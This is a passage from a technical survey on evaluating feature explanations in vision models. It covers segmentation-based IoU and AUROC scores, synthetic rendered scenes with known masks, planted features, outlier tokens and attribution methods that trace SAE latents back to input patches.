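The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a difference of 0.03 could be large on one scale and negligible on the other. A control experiment on 1,000 Gemma 3 features gives a better sense of scale. Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions, or with other features' directions, and scored the resulting descriptions as if they described the original feature.

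| Description from | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 |
| Steering with the right direction | 0.204 | 0.691 |
| Both, blacked out | 0.209 | 0.806 |

A description unrelated to the feature already reaches an IoU of 0.14 or 0.15. The original pipeline lacked this baseline, against which a score of 0.20 is much less impressive than it is against 0.005. A likely reason is that most ImageNet photographs have one large subject, which both the firing region and the outline tend to overlap regardless of the phrase.

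Steering with the right direction instead of the random one raises IoU by 0.055, and adding the top images raises it by only another 0.005. The corresponding gains in AUROC are 0.252 and 0.115. So IoU is useful for distinguishing relevant descriptions from irrelevant ones, at least on average over many features, but nearly useless for choosing between two relevant ones. Gu and colleagues also found that IoU varied little, from 0.232 to 0.248, across explanations based on four different sets of evidence.

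Some of this insensitivity is unavoidable. "Bird" and "small bird with a pale tail" lead to the same outline in a picture of one such bird, so IoU cannot show which description is better. The choice of segmenter may also matter more than the choice of description. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tried four segmenters in the same explanation method. In one comparison, on a single range of activations, mean IoU was 0.189 with one segmenter and 0.269 with another, a difference of 0.08, compared with 0.03 across all of Ferrando and colleagues' middle-layer results. Changing the segmenter can also change the labels, so the outlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, IoU scores from papers that use different segmenters are not comparable.

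### Background features described as animals

In all four comparisons, heatmaps gave a lower IoU but a higher AUROC than blacked-out images, so the choice between these two ways of presenting the images depends on which score a researcher uses.

The reason may be what Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias, where the model describes the animal in the foreground even though the feature fires on the background. For example, on 300 features, InternVL3 named an animal 125 times with heatmaps but only 19 times with the rest of the image blacked out. Gemma 3's counts were similar, at 125 and 23. Adding steering to the heatmaps only reduced the counts to 116 for Gemma 3 and 117 for InternVL3.

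Steering alone never led to a background feature being described as an animal. But the team seems to have used the steering descriptions to identify the background features, in which case the count for steering had to be zero. They also picked the 300 features for their large differences in IoU between steering and top images, so 125 of 300 is not an estimate of how common the bias is among all features.

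In one example, the model was given a feature's top images and described the feature as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. Steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with dark berries. If the feature responds to branches, the first description should get a low IoU, because the segmenter is likely to include the bird. But it could easily get a high AUROC, because images generated from it would also contain a branch. The team did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by generating birds without branches and branches without birds, and checking which activate the feature.

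Steering has its own biases. When the team gave three Gemma 3 models a blank image without steering, the largest described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller ones correctly described a white surface. Running this check before steering helps identify suspect descriptions, which are those that resemble the model's answer to the blank image.

### Captioning the cells of a grid

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) replaces the segmenter with a language model that never sees the image. The method divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 captions each cell. A Gemma language model then writes an explanation of the feature, using the captions from five top images and the feature's average activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. The same model then predicts the activation in all 160 cells of ten new images,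 five top and five random, using only the explanation and the new captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection, the mean score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK SAEs did worst, with no mean above 0.17. For one combination, shuffling the captions between cells lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01. This shows that the predictions depend on the captions and don't just reflect how often the feature fires.

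The study compared the language model with 16 people on two features, one for branches and one for water. The people saw the images instead of captions and used a three-point scale. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Over 14 images, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Two features are too few to show that the method agrees with people in general.

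This score mixes errors from several steps, much as the segmentation pipeline does. The captioner can miss something, the explainer can draw the wrong conclusion, and the predictor can misjudge a cell, so a low score is not always due to the feature, as the study acknowledges. The cells are also coarse. On a 16 by 16 patch grid, each contains 16 patches, so features for eyes and for heads will often be active in the same cell.

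A good score doesn't necessarily show that the explanation predicts where in an image a feature fires, either. Suppose a feature fires equally in half the cells of each top image and nowhere in the random images. If the language model predicts the same positive value for every cell of the top images and zero for the rest, the correlation is 0.58, even though the predictions don't differ between cells of the same image. Computing the correlation within each image, or shuffling captions only between cells of the same image, would test whether the explanation predicts location.

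### Checks to run first

Before using a segmenter to score thousands of features, researchers should look at a random sample of its outlines for the descriptions they plan to test. They can check, as Carion and colleagues did when building their dataset, whether each outline is accurate and relevant to the phrase and whether it includes every instance. Reviewers should see the phrase and the outline but not the activation map, which could influence their judgement. The sample should also include images without the named thing, to show how often the segmenter outlines something anyway. If 80 of 100 outlines are acceptable, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to decide whether to continue.

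The next check is to run the segmenter on labels that have human masks and compute its IoU with those masks for each label. The result can vary a lot between sets of labels. SAM 3's mean IoU is 65.2% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but 13.8% on a version of ADE20K with 847 labels. Because IoU is symmetric, scoring a feature that fired on exactly the human mask against the segmenter's mask would give the segmenter's IoU. If that IoU is 0.35 for "branch", then 0.30 is a good score for a branch feature.

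For labels that have both human masks and segmenter masks, researchers can also score the same features with each and compare the rankings. If the best "branch" feature under human masks ranks fortieth under the segmenter's masks, the segmenter is not good enough for choosing features. Researchers can also swap in another feature's description and score it on the original feature's top images, to see how high an irrelevant description can score.

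## Building synthetic scenes in which the responsible region is known

A renderer, the software that turns a description of a scene into an image, starts with a list of every object, its position and its appearance, whereas a segmenter has to find an object before outlining it. The renderer can therefore produce exact masks for properties such as "red" or "metal" as well as for whole objects. Researchers can also render a scene twice with a single difference between the two images.

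Getting the masks takes little extra work. For example, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* describes rendering every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object. Each pixel's colour in the second image then identifies its object. A partly hidden object's mask contains only its visible part.

### A red feature that passes for a cube feature

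Suppose a feature fires on anything red, and a researcher tests it on 200 scenes with one object each. All the objects cover the same number of patches, and the feature fires on exactly the patches of the red ones. In one version of the test, 100 scenes contain a red cube and 100 contain a blue sphere. In a balanced version, a red cube, a blue cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere each appear in 50 scenes.

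| Scenes | Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cube red, every sphere blue | cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every cube red, every sphere blue | red | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | cube | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Balanced | red | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When every cube is red and every sphere is blue, the masks for "cube" and "red" are identical, so no score can separate the two labels, however many such scenes are rendered. In balanced scenes, where half the cubes and half the spheres are red, a feature that responds to red fires on only half the cubes, and half of its firings are on spheres.

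A partial correlation also inflates the score. If a share $r$ of the cubes and a share $1-r$ of the spheres are red, and there are equally many of each, the red feature's IoU with the "cube" masks is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.9$ this is 0.82, which would look excellent for a real feature. "Red" would score even higher, but the researcher would see that only if they thought to test it.

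Balanced scenes also reveal features that fire only on objects with two particular properties. A feature that fires only on red cubes has an IoU of 0.50 with both "cube" and "red" but 1 with "red cube", so the list of labels should include combinations.

### From a list of factors to pairs of images

The same idea works for any number of properties. The steps are:

1. Choose the factors, meaning the properties that will vary, and the values each can take.
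2. Make all combinations of values equally common.
3. Draw each object's position and size at random, independently of its other properties.
4. Render scenes with the target present, then render each one again with the target absent, moved or recoloured.
5. Record how much the feature's activation changes, and on which patches.

CLEVR, a widely used collection of rendered scenes, has three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 kinds of object. Rendering each kind alone at ten random positions would take only 960 scenes. Drawing the properties at random also works well for large sets, but in a set of 100 scenes, two unrelated yes-or-no properties typically have a correlation of about 0.1 by chance.

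Some correlations remain even when the factors are perfectly balanced. In the image, a sphere covers 79% of the area covered by a cube of the same width that faces the camera, so a feature that responds more strongly to large objects will also respond slightly more strongly to cubes. Objects further from the camera look smaller and, if they stand on the same ground, appear higher in the image. Researchers can measure each object's area and position in the finished image and check whether either is correlated with its shape or colour.

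The pairs help because different features react differently to the same edit. If the original image shows a red cube on the left, one would expect the following:

| The feature responds to | Cube removed | Cube moved to the right | Cube turned blue | Red sphere in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubes | stops | fires on the right | no change | stops |
| anything red | stops | fires on the right | stops | no change |
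| any object | stops | fires on the right | no change | no change |
| objects on the left | stops | stops | no change | no change |

Removing the cube, the edit most people would try first, has the same effect on all four features. The other three edits together distinguish them.

For the last step, let $a_i$ be the activation on patch $i$ in the original image, $a_i'$ the activation after the edit, and $E$ the set of patches whose pixels the edit changed. The two sums

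$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = \sum_{i \in E} (a_i' - a_i), \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i \notin E} (a_i' - a_i)$$

separate the change at the edited place from the change everywhere else. If removing the cube gives $\Delta_{\text{in}} = -30$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}} = -1$, the feature was firing on the cube. If it gives 0 and −20, the feature was firing somewhere else because of the cube. When an object moves, its old and new places need separate sums, because otherwise the loss in one cancels the gain in the other.

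$E$ is often larger than the object's mask, because removing a cube also removes its shadow and its reflection in shiny neighbours. Subtracting one image from the other shows which pixels changed. Some renderers add random noise, so rendering a few unchanged scenes twice helps measure how much the feature varies from noise alone.

For SAE latents, it is simpler to record whether the latent switches on or off. Klotz and colleagues score each image pair +1 if a matched latent switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it does neither, then average the scores. If adding a striped belly to a bird switches the latent on in 70 of 100 pairs and off in 5, the average is 0.65. Unlike the image generator that made their pairs, a renderer changes only what is edited in the scene description, apart from side effects such as shadows.

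### Scenes that already exist

Several teams have published rendered scenes, so researchers may not need to build their own. CLEVR-XAI adds masks to CLEVR-style scenes, which show cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface and come with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of realistic kitchens with ingredients for different recipes. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of simple shape scenes that lead to different answers to the same question.

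| Scenes | Size | What the maker knows | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each | A mask per object, and the objects each question refers to | Heatmaps for one model's outputs |
| FunnyBirds | 50,500 images of 50 species | Masks for five body parts, each of which can be removed | Explanations of outputs, and the prototypes inside one classifier |
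| PseudoKitchens | 12,000 images, 10 recipes | A mask per ingredient, and a file for rendering each scene again | SAE features, scored per image without the masks |
| Paired shapes | 400 images for each of three tasks | Shape, colour, place, and the answer for each image | Groups of internal vectors |

None of these four studies compared the activation maps of individual neurons or SAE latents with the masks. CLEVR-XAI has tested only output explanations. It uses mass share to score ten methods for showing which pixels led a question-answering network to its answer. Its masks would work just as well for features, and Goldberg and colleagues included CLEVR among the datasets for their concept vectors.

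In CLEVR-XAI, keeping only objects larger than 1,000 pixels raised the plain gradient method's score on the same network from 0.49 to 0.82 for simple questions. The best method's score rose from 0.85 to 0.91. A comparison between two features is therefore unfair if one was tested on larger objects than the other.

FunnyBirds comes closer to testing internal features. Most of the paper again evaluates explanations of outputs, across 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. But it also examines ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training image. Of 1,000 patches that the network matched to a prototype, only 510 shared a body part with the prototype's own patch. Among the matched patches, 26.3% touched no body part, and 18.5% touched four or five of the five parts. With photographs, a person would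 have had to judge each pair by eye.

In PseudoKitchens, ingredients appear together because recipes need them. Mince and chilli, for example, occur only in the chilli recipe, which always includes both. A feature that detects mince would get an almost perfect score for "contains chilli" on image labels alone. Masks would show which ingredient the feature detects if it fires on the ingredient itself. Removing the mince from the scene file and rendering again would show this even if the feature fires elsewhere in the image. Rendering takes about ten seconds per image on a high-end graphics card, so a thousand edited scenes would take less than three hours.

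The PseudoKitchens paper reports results on SAE features. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise broad concepts such as "contains vegetables". The classifier represents each concept with one short vector. They then trained SAEs on these vectors and used the latents as labels for narrower concepts such as "contains onions". A new model trained on these labels predicted the narrower concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a model of the same design trained without them. These means exclude any narrower concept for which no latent reached an AUROC of 0.7. The vectors describe the whole image, so there were no activation maps to compare with the masks.

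### The rule behind the label and the cue in the model

Whoever makes a synthetic scene knows what it contains and which rule determined its label, but not which cue a model learned from those labels. If the rule is "cube or sphere", a network can classify the scenes correctly using whole objects, only their corners, or the shape of the shadow.

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) acknowledge in *CENDRe* that there is no direct ground truth for what a convolutional network relies on. Their method, also called CENDRe, finds recurring patterns in networks that classify time series, such as vibrations from a machine. They tested it on artificial series of 400 time steps with square, triangular or round bumps inserted, and assumed that a network trained to classify the series would use the bumps. In one network trained to distinguish squares from triangles, CENDRe gave the corners of the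 square more weight than the rest. If the network really uses only the corners, the mask for the whole square is too large, and a method that outlines the full square scores better than it should. The team therefore chose a score that doesn't require a map to fill the mask.

The network could fairly often tell a square bump from a triangular one by the average value of the series, without using the bump's shape. A square bump 40 steps long and 1 unit high adds 40 to the sum of the series, while a triangular one of the same length and height adds only 20. However, the slow waves underneath would make this cue unreliable.

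With more complicated tasks, it isn't clear which mask is correct. One CLEVR-XAI question identifies a small shiny sphere and then refers to the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A second mask adds the other small objects, and a third also adds a large shiny cylinder, since finding the sphere involves looking through the shiny objects. Each mask assumes a different way of answering the question, and the network may not use any of them.

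Features of a pretrained model such as DINOv2 have a similar problem, even though nobody trained the model on the scenes' labels. A feature that matches "metal" perfectly in CLEVR could be responding to bright highlights instead. The researcher can fix this by adding highlights to the list of factors, but has to think of them first.

#### Leaving the model only one way to succeed

One can train a network on a task that it cannot solve without the intended cue. CLEVR-XAI's questions about colour come close to this. If the colours are random, the network must look at the cube to answer "What colour is the small cube?", since neither the grey surface nor the other objects contain the answer. Restricting the test to these questions raised the scores of the three best methods by at most 0.02. CLEVR-XAI concludes that the network also focuses on the target object for other types of question. This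 evidence is indirect, because it relies on the heatmap methods that the benchmark is supposed to test.

Holzapfel and colleagues control other cues by adding a third shape that doesn't determine the class. In one version, this shape appears in half of the series in each class, so it carries no information about the class. In another, it appears in 60% of one class and 40% of the other. A network that used only this shape would be right 60% of the time, so higher accuracy shows that the network uses something else, though it may use the extra shape too.

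This is why the network's accuracy is worth checking. The CLEVR-XAI network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, so it must have learned something close to the intended rule. On PseudoKitchens, an ordinary classifier named the right recipe for only 67% of the images. Some of its errors may be due to ingredients that are hidden or out of the frame, but it may also have missed many of the intended cues.

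As tasks become more complex, it gets harder to rule out every shortcut. Holzapfel and colleagues decided against a multichannel version of their frequency test because a network would probably have learned other patterns in the signal. Such tests also require training a new network, and what holds for a small network trained on shapes may not hold for DINOv2.

#### Planting a feature

Another approach is to put a known feature into the data and see whether the test finds it. The simplest version needs no neural network. The feature's value for each patch is the average red value minus the larger of the average green and blue values, with negative results set to zero. This artificial feature responds to red by construction, so if the scoring procedure labels it "cube", either the scenes or the procedure must be wrong.

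Planting many features at once can test whether an SAE recovers them. Mencattini and colleagues start with a known dictionary of directions and generate a map of where each direction is active. Some maps contain smooth regions that cover many neighbouring patches, and others contain small local spots. If row $i$ of $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ holds the smooth and local activations on patch $i$, and $\mathbf{D}$ holds the directions, the artificial activations are

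$$\mathbf{H} = (\mathbf{S} + \mathbf{R})\,\mathbf{D} + \text{noise}$$

The SAE receives only $\mathbf{H}$ and has to find the directions. In 288 of 300 settings, SAEs that encourage neighbouring patches to share features recovered the planted concepts better than standard ones. However, the artificial data and the modified SAEs were designed around the same assumption about neighbouring patches, which gave the modified SAEs an advantage. They also did better on real DINOv2 activations, which is more important evidence.

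*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applies the same idea to SAEs for language models and treats it as a minimum test. Its artificial activations are sums of a few directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. One type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features and did not learn the planted features, a failure that reconstruction error alone would not have revealed.

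The correct answer is certain only for planted features. But these features test the SAE or the scoring procedure, and don't show what a particular feature of DINOv2 encodes.

#### Removing the supposed cue

FunnyBirds is designed to test cues by removing them. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the renderer can leave out any of them. Covering part of a photograph creates an image unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output may change because the image is unfamiliar, not because the cue is gone. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If the remaining parts fit several species, the model learns to give those species equal probability.

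Removing a part may have little effect even when the network uses that part. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. For roughly 40% of species in such a draw, no other species has the same tail and wings. The network can recognise such a bird without its beak, so removing the beak may hardly change the score even if the network normally uses it. Hesse and colleagues point out that removing one part at a time treats the parts as if the network processed each separately, which need not be true.

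Salazar and colleagues found something similar in vision-language models, which can read information about the image directly from the vectors of the image patches or first copy it into the vectors of the question's words. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the models switched to the other one and still answered correctly. A test based only on blocking would have made the direct route look unimportant.

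This is less of a problem when the aim is to explain a feature. The researcher can remove the beak and measure the feature's activation, so it doesn't matter that the network could identify the species from the tail. The feature might still respond to either of two parts, in which case it stays active until both are gone. With five parts, there are only 32 combinations of present and missing parts, so the researcher can render them all.

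### When the cue is something missing

A network can also learn to use an object's absence as a cue. If one class of images contains a cube and the other contains nothing, detecting that the cube is missing works as well as detecting the cube. A feature that encodes the cube's absence will match none of the object masks.

Holzapfel and colleagues therefore give each inserted shape a second mask, which covers everywhere the shape is absent. A pattern that matches this mask counts as a correct discovery. Similar masks for images could provide a label for features like those that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, which fire everywhere except on the target object.

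Absence masks are so large that good scores are easy to get. A bump of 40 steps in a series of 400 leaves an absence mask of 360 steps, so a uniform map has 90% of its value inside the mask. If a cube covers 12 of an image's 256 patches, the absence mask covers 95% of the image, and almost any feature that doesn't fire on the cube will have high precision. When there is no cube, the mask is the whole image, so every location counts as correct.

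Pairs are more informative here. Removing the cube should make a "no cube" feature more active, but it should also make a feature for empty ground more active, because it reveals the ground behind the cube. Replacing the cube with a sphere of about the same size distinguishes the two features, since only the "no cube" feature should then become more active. The same check is useful for FunnyBirds, where training on incomplete birds could lead a network to learn features such as "beak missing".

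### From rendered scenes to photographs

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial birds don't fully represent natural images, but some evidence suggests that this matters little for their results. When they added real backgrounds and textured parts, the quantitative results barely changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Their finding that many ProtoPNet matches make little sense to people also agrees with an earlier study with human participants. However, these networks could adapt to the artificial birds during training, which a pretrained model has not had the chance to do.

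Salazar and colleagues give a clear example of a result that does not carry over. They ran the model Qwen3-VL-4B on one image of a pair and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the other image. To measure how far this moved the prediction towards the other image's answer, they used

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{swapped}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

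where each $P$ is the probability of the other image's answer. If it is 0.02 for the original image, 0.98 for the other image and 0.50 after the swap, the restoration is 0.5.

They also swapped the vectors of all the question's words between the two images, in every layer, and checked which image the answer matched. If the answer matched the other image, the information about that image must have come through the words' vectors.

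| Task | Answer came through the words, shape scenes | Answer came through the words, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object | 0% | 89.9% |

The shape scenes and the photographs led to the same conclusions for the first two tasks but opposite conclusions for the position task. Someone who had studied only the shapes would have looked for the position information in the wrong vectors.

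Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question, while the position scenes contained a single shape. The pairs also differed because the team made the photographic ones by mirroring images with objects on the left or right, while the shapes had four possible positions. Adding more shapes to the artificial scenes would test this explanation and show whether realism matters or only clutter.

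Many pretrained features, such as those for fur or printed text, may never respond to cubes on a grey surface. Setting each channel's threshold relative to its activations on the rendered scenes hides this. Suppose a channel's top 0.5% of activations on photographs are above 12, and its highest value on any rendered scene is 1.5. If the researcher recomputes the threshold on the rendered scenes, the channel still gets a firing region, made up of activations that would count as background on a photograph. Researchers should therefore set the threshold using photographs and report how many features reach it on the rendered scenes.

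More realistic scenes can increase that number. PseudoKitchens is closer to photographs than CLEVR, but its recipes bring back correlations between ingredients. An earlier SAE benchmark pastes separate objects into a collage and checks whether each kind of object has its own latent. Klotz and colleagues warn that its lack of visual richness may make it less suitable for large SAEs.

Hesse and colleagues recommend using tests on natural images alongside their own. For a single feature, the natural-image test can be small, because the researcher already knows from the synthetic scenes which comparison matters. If a supposed cube feature appears to respond to red in those scenes, the researcher can collect forty photographs of red things that aren't cubes, such as tomatoes and fire engines, and forty of cardboard boxes. If the feature fires on most of the red objects and almost none of the boxes,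 it responds to red in photographs too.

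## Testing whether the region where a feature fires is what makes it fire

All the scores so far compare where a feature fires with where something is in the image. In a vision transformer, the pixels that cause a feature to fire can lie outside the region where it fires, but interpretations of these scores usually assume that they lie inside it. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image generator, makes the same assumption. For each feature, it finds the position with the highest activation in each image, cuts out a patch around it, and keeps the patches with the strongest activations as the feature's visual evidence.

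### How a patch picks up information from elsewhere

A patch's vector initially depends only on the patch's own pixels and position. Each self-attention layer then adds information from other patches. Leaving out normalisation and the division into several attention heads, the vector of patch $i$ changes to

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,V\mathbf{x}_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$, and the learned matrix $V$ determines what patch $j$ passes on. The attention weights of each patch add up to 1. If a feature reads the new vector with weights $\mathbf{w}$, its value is

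$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot V\mathbf{x}_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch of grass contributes 0.1 to the feature through its own content. Of its attention weight, 30% goes to the patches of a nearby dog, each with a value of 8 to pass on, and the rest goes to patches that pass on nothing. The feature's value on the grass is 0.1 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.5. Without the dog, it would be 0.1. The activation map shows a bright patch of grass, and a comparison with masks counts it as a hit for "grass" and a false alarm for "dog".

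A convolutional layer can move information by a few positions at most, because it only combines inputs within its window, while a single attention layer can bring in information from the opposite corner of the image.

### Outlier tokens

Some displaced activations occur on patches whose vectors seem to no longer describe the patch's own content. In many large vision transformers, a few patch vectors (tokens) have a much higher norm, or length, than the rest. Researchers call these outlier tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that classifiers trained on single outlier tokens were much better at identifying what the whole image showed than classifiers trained on single ordinary tokens. The paper's hypothesis is that large, sufficiently trained models detect redundant patches, discard their local content and use their tokens to store information about the whole image.

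Its remedy is to train the model with registers, extra vectors that DINOv3 also has. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers to already trained models without retraining them.

Outlier tokens tend to appear in uniform background, so a feature that fires on an outlier in a blue sky could easily be mislabeled "sky". It is less clear what such a feature encodes. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that features on outlier tokens were more often associated with structure and texture, while register features matched high-level concepts better.

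The definition of an outlier also varies. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. On a grid of 256 patches, that is about five per image, even in a model whose norms are all similar. A fixed cut-off avoids this, but someone has to choose it for each model.

### Shifting the image by one patch

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measure how much the location of a feature's activation depends on the surroundings. They cut two crops from the same image, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. On a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 169 patches (13 × 13) with identical pixels. Only the patches' positions in the grid and a strip along the edges differ. A feature that depends on a patch's own content should fire on the same content in both crops.

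The team scales each of the two activation maps to a total of 1 and computes the earth mover's distance between them, which is the smallest average distance activation has to move to turn one map into the other. The contextual dependency score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the feature's five top images. If a feature fires on a single patch, and that patch is three rows and four columns away in the second crop, the distance is 5 and the score is $5/(13\sqrt{2}) = 0.27$.

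Most SAE features in three CLIP models had low scores, but the histograms also had separate peaks at high scores. *Beyond Semantics* set a cut-off between the low scores and these peaks for each model (0.14, 0.20 and 0.13). The table, based on the paper's supplement, shows how many features scored above the cut-off and how active they were as a group.

| CLIP model | Context-dependent features | Activation on outlier tokens | Activation on other tokens |
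|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) | 83.5 | 1.7 |
| L/14 | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) | 171.6 | 2.7 |
| L/14-336px | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) | 173.7 | 8.9 |

The context-dependent features are therefore mostly features of outlier tokens. In the first two models, the stable features are less active on outliers than elsewhere. In L/14-336px, they are more active on outliers too (89.3 compared with 50.9), perhaps because this model has learned stable features for plain background.

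The outliers also move. In the supplement's test of DINOv2, attention to outliers shifted by an average of 7.0 patch widths between the two crops, compared with 0.6 for attention to other patches. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which on average gives larger distances between a few isolated points than between two spread-out maps. But the crops were offset by one patch, so a shift of seven shows that the outliers are not tied to particular content.

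Ro and colleagues then removed each group of features from the patch vectors and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. For B/16, removing the stable features cut the segmentation score on ADE20K from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the context-dependent ones left it at 26.0. Mask comparisons are therefore a reasonable test for the stable group, but a context-dependent feature can fail such a test and still carry information about the image. In L/14-336px, removing the stable features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

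A high score shows that a feature is sensitive to context or position, which could also be true of a noisy feature. A low score does not show that the evidence is local, because a feature that always fires on the grass right beside a dog would fire on the same grass in both crops and count as stable.

### Tracing a feature back to the input

Detecting this steady kind of displacement requires a method that traces the activation back to the pixels. Han and colleagues developed one for SAE latents, called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model. For a given latent and image, CaFE scores each input patch by how much it contributes to the latent's activation. The resulting map, which they call the effective receptive field, estimates the evidence region described in earlier sections.

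CaFE computes the scores by applying attribution methods, which researchers usually apply to a classifier's output, to a single latent. The method that worked best, AttnLRP, passes the latent's value backwards through the SAE encoder and then the transformer, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. In an invented example, a latent has the value 6.0 on a patch of floor. AttnLRP might assign 3.5 of this to some pills on the floor, 1.5 to a face, 0.2 to the patch itself and 0.8 to the rest of the image.

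A latent named "Despair" is a similar example. Its highest activation is on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlights spilled pills. The latent reportedly fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Testing this combination requires images with the pills but no frowning face, and images with the frowning face but no pills.

#### The insertion test

To check the attributions, the team used the insertion test, which adds patches to a blank image in order of importance. The score is the area under the curve of the feature's activation as the patches are added. The invented numbers below show the activation, as a share of its original value, for two ways of ordering the patches.

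| Share of patches inserted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by attribution | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Ordered by activation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

In the real test, ordering patches by attribution beat ordering them by activation across the layers, and AttnLRP beat Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. Attribution helped a little even for features that fire because of what is in the patches where they fire. These results support the method well, but the test images are mostly blank and look nothing like CLIP's training data. The patches that restore a feature's activation on a blank canvas may not be the ones that matter in the full photograph.

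#### How common displaced features are

The team also reviewed the first 100 latents in each layer by hand, flagging those whose most active patches did not match the attribution map. Before layer 9, these non-local features were rare, and all were features of the class token, the vector that summarises the image. They became much more common in later layers, peaking at about 14% in layer 22.

With 100 latents, a count of 14 is compatible with a true share of roughly 9% to 22%. The sample was also not random, because it consisted of the first latents of a Matryoshka SAE, which tend to be its most general. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. The count also depends on accurate attribution maps, because a faulty map could make an ordinary feature look displaced.

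#### What changed in the 2026 version

In May 2026 the same team published a broader framework in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They keep the procedure but rename it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, dropping the word "causal". They describe the insertion test as a proxy for whether the selected patches are sufficient and say that the framework does not claim "formal causal identification", which is a fairer description of what attribution can do.

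In one of the paper's more detailed examples, the most active patches of a layer-22 latent seem arbitrary, but its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The team concludes that the latent represents "three".

AttnLRP gives each patch a separate score for every entry of its vector. Kim and colleagues combine a patch's scores into one number, the length of the vector they form, which is never negative. A patch that suppresses the latent can therefore look as important on these maps as one that activates it.

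Class-token features have no firing region at all, so a top patch cannot explain them. For a latent named "Green Image", the attribution maps cover green areas throughout the scene. Gu and colleagues take a different route and trace class-token latents back to patch latents in the layer before. If $\mathbf{g}_p$ is the gradient of the class-token latent with respect to patch $p$, the importance of patch latent $k$ is

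$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\; \mathbf{g}_p\cdot\mathbf{w}_k \right|$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is its activation and $\mathbf{w}_k$ its decoder direction. They then check the result by intervening. They change the patch vectors along the highest-scoring directions, run the last block and record how the class-token latent responds. It responded more consistently than when they changed the patches along the raw gradient.

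### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

The clearest cases of displacement are what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and ranked the latents by their contribution to a linear classifier. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fired across much of the image but not on the animal. This latent stopped firing when the animal was removed, so it wasn't an ordinary background feature. They interpret it as "not the object, but the object exists".

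To find the evidence region, they hid random parts of the image, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. A patch's importance is the average activation over the versions in which it is visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{x}\odot\mathbf{m}) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the random mask and $f$ the latent's activation. The animal consistently came out as the most important region.

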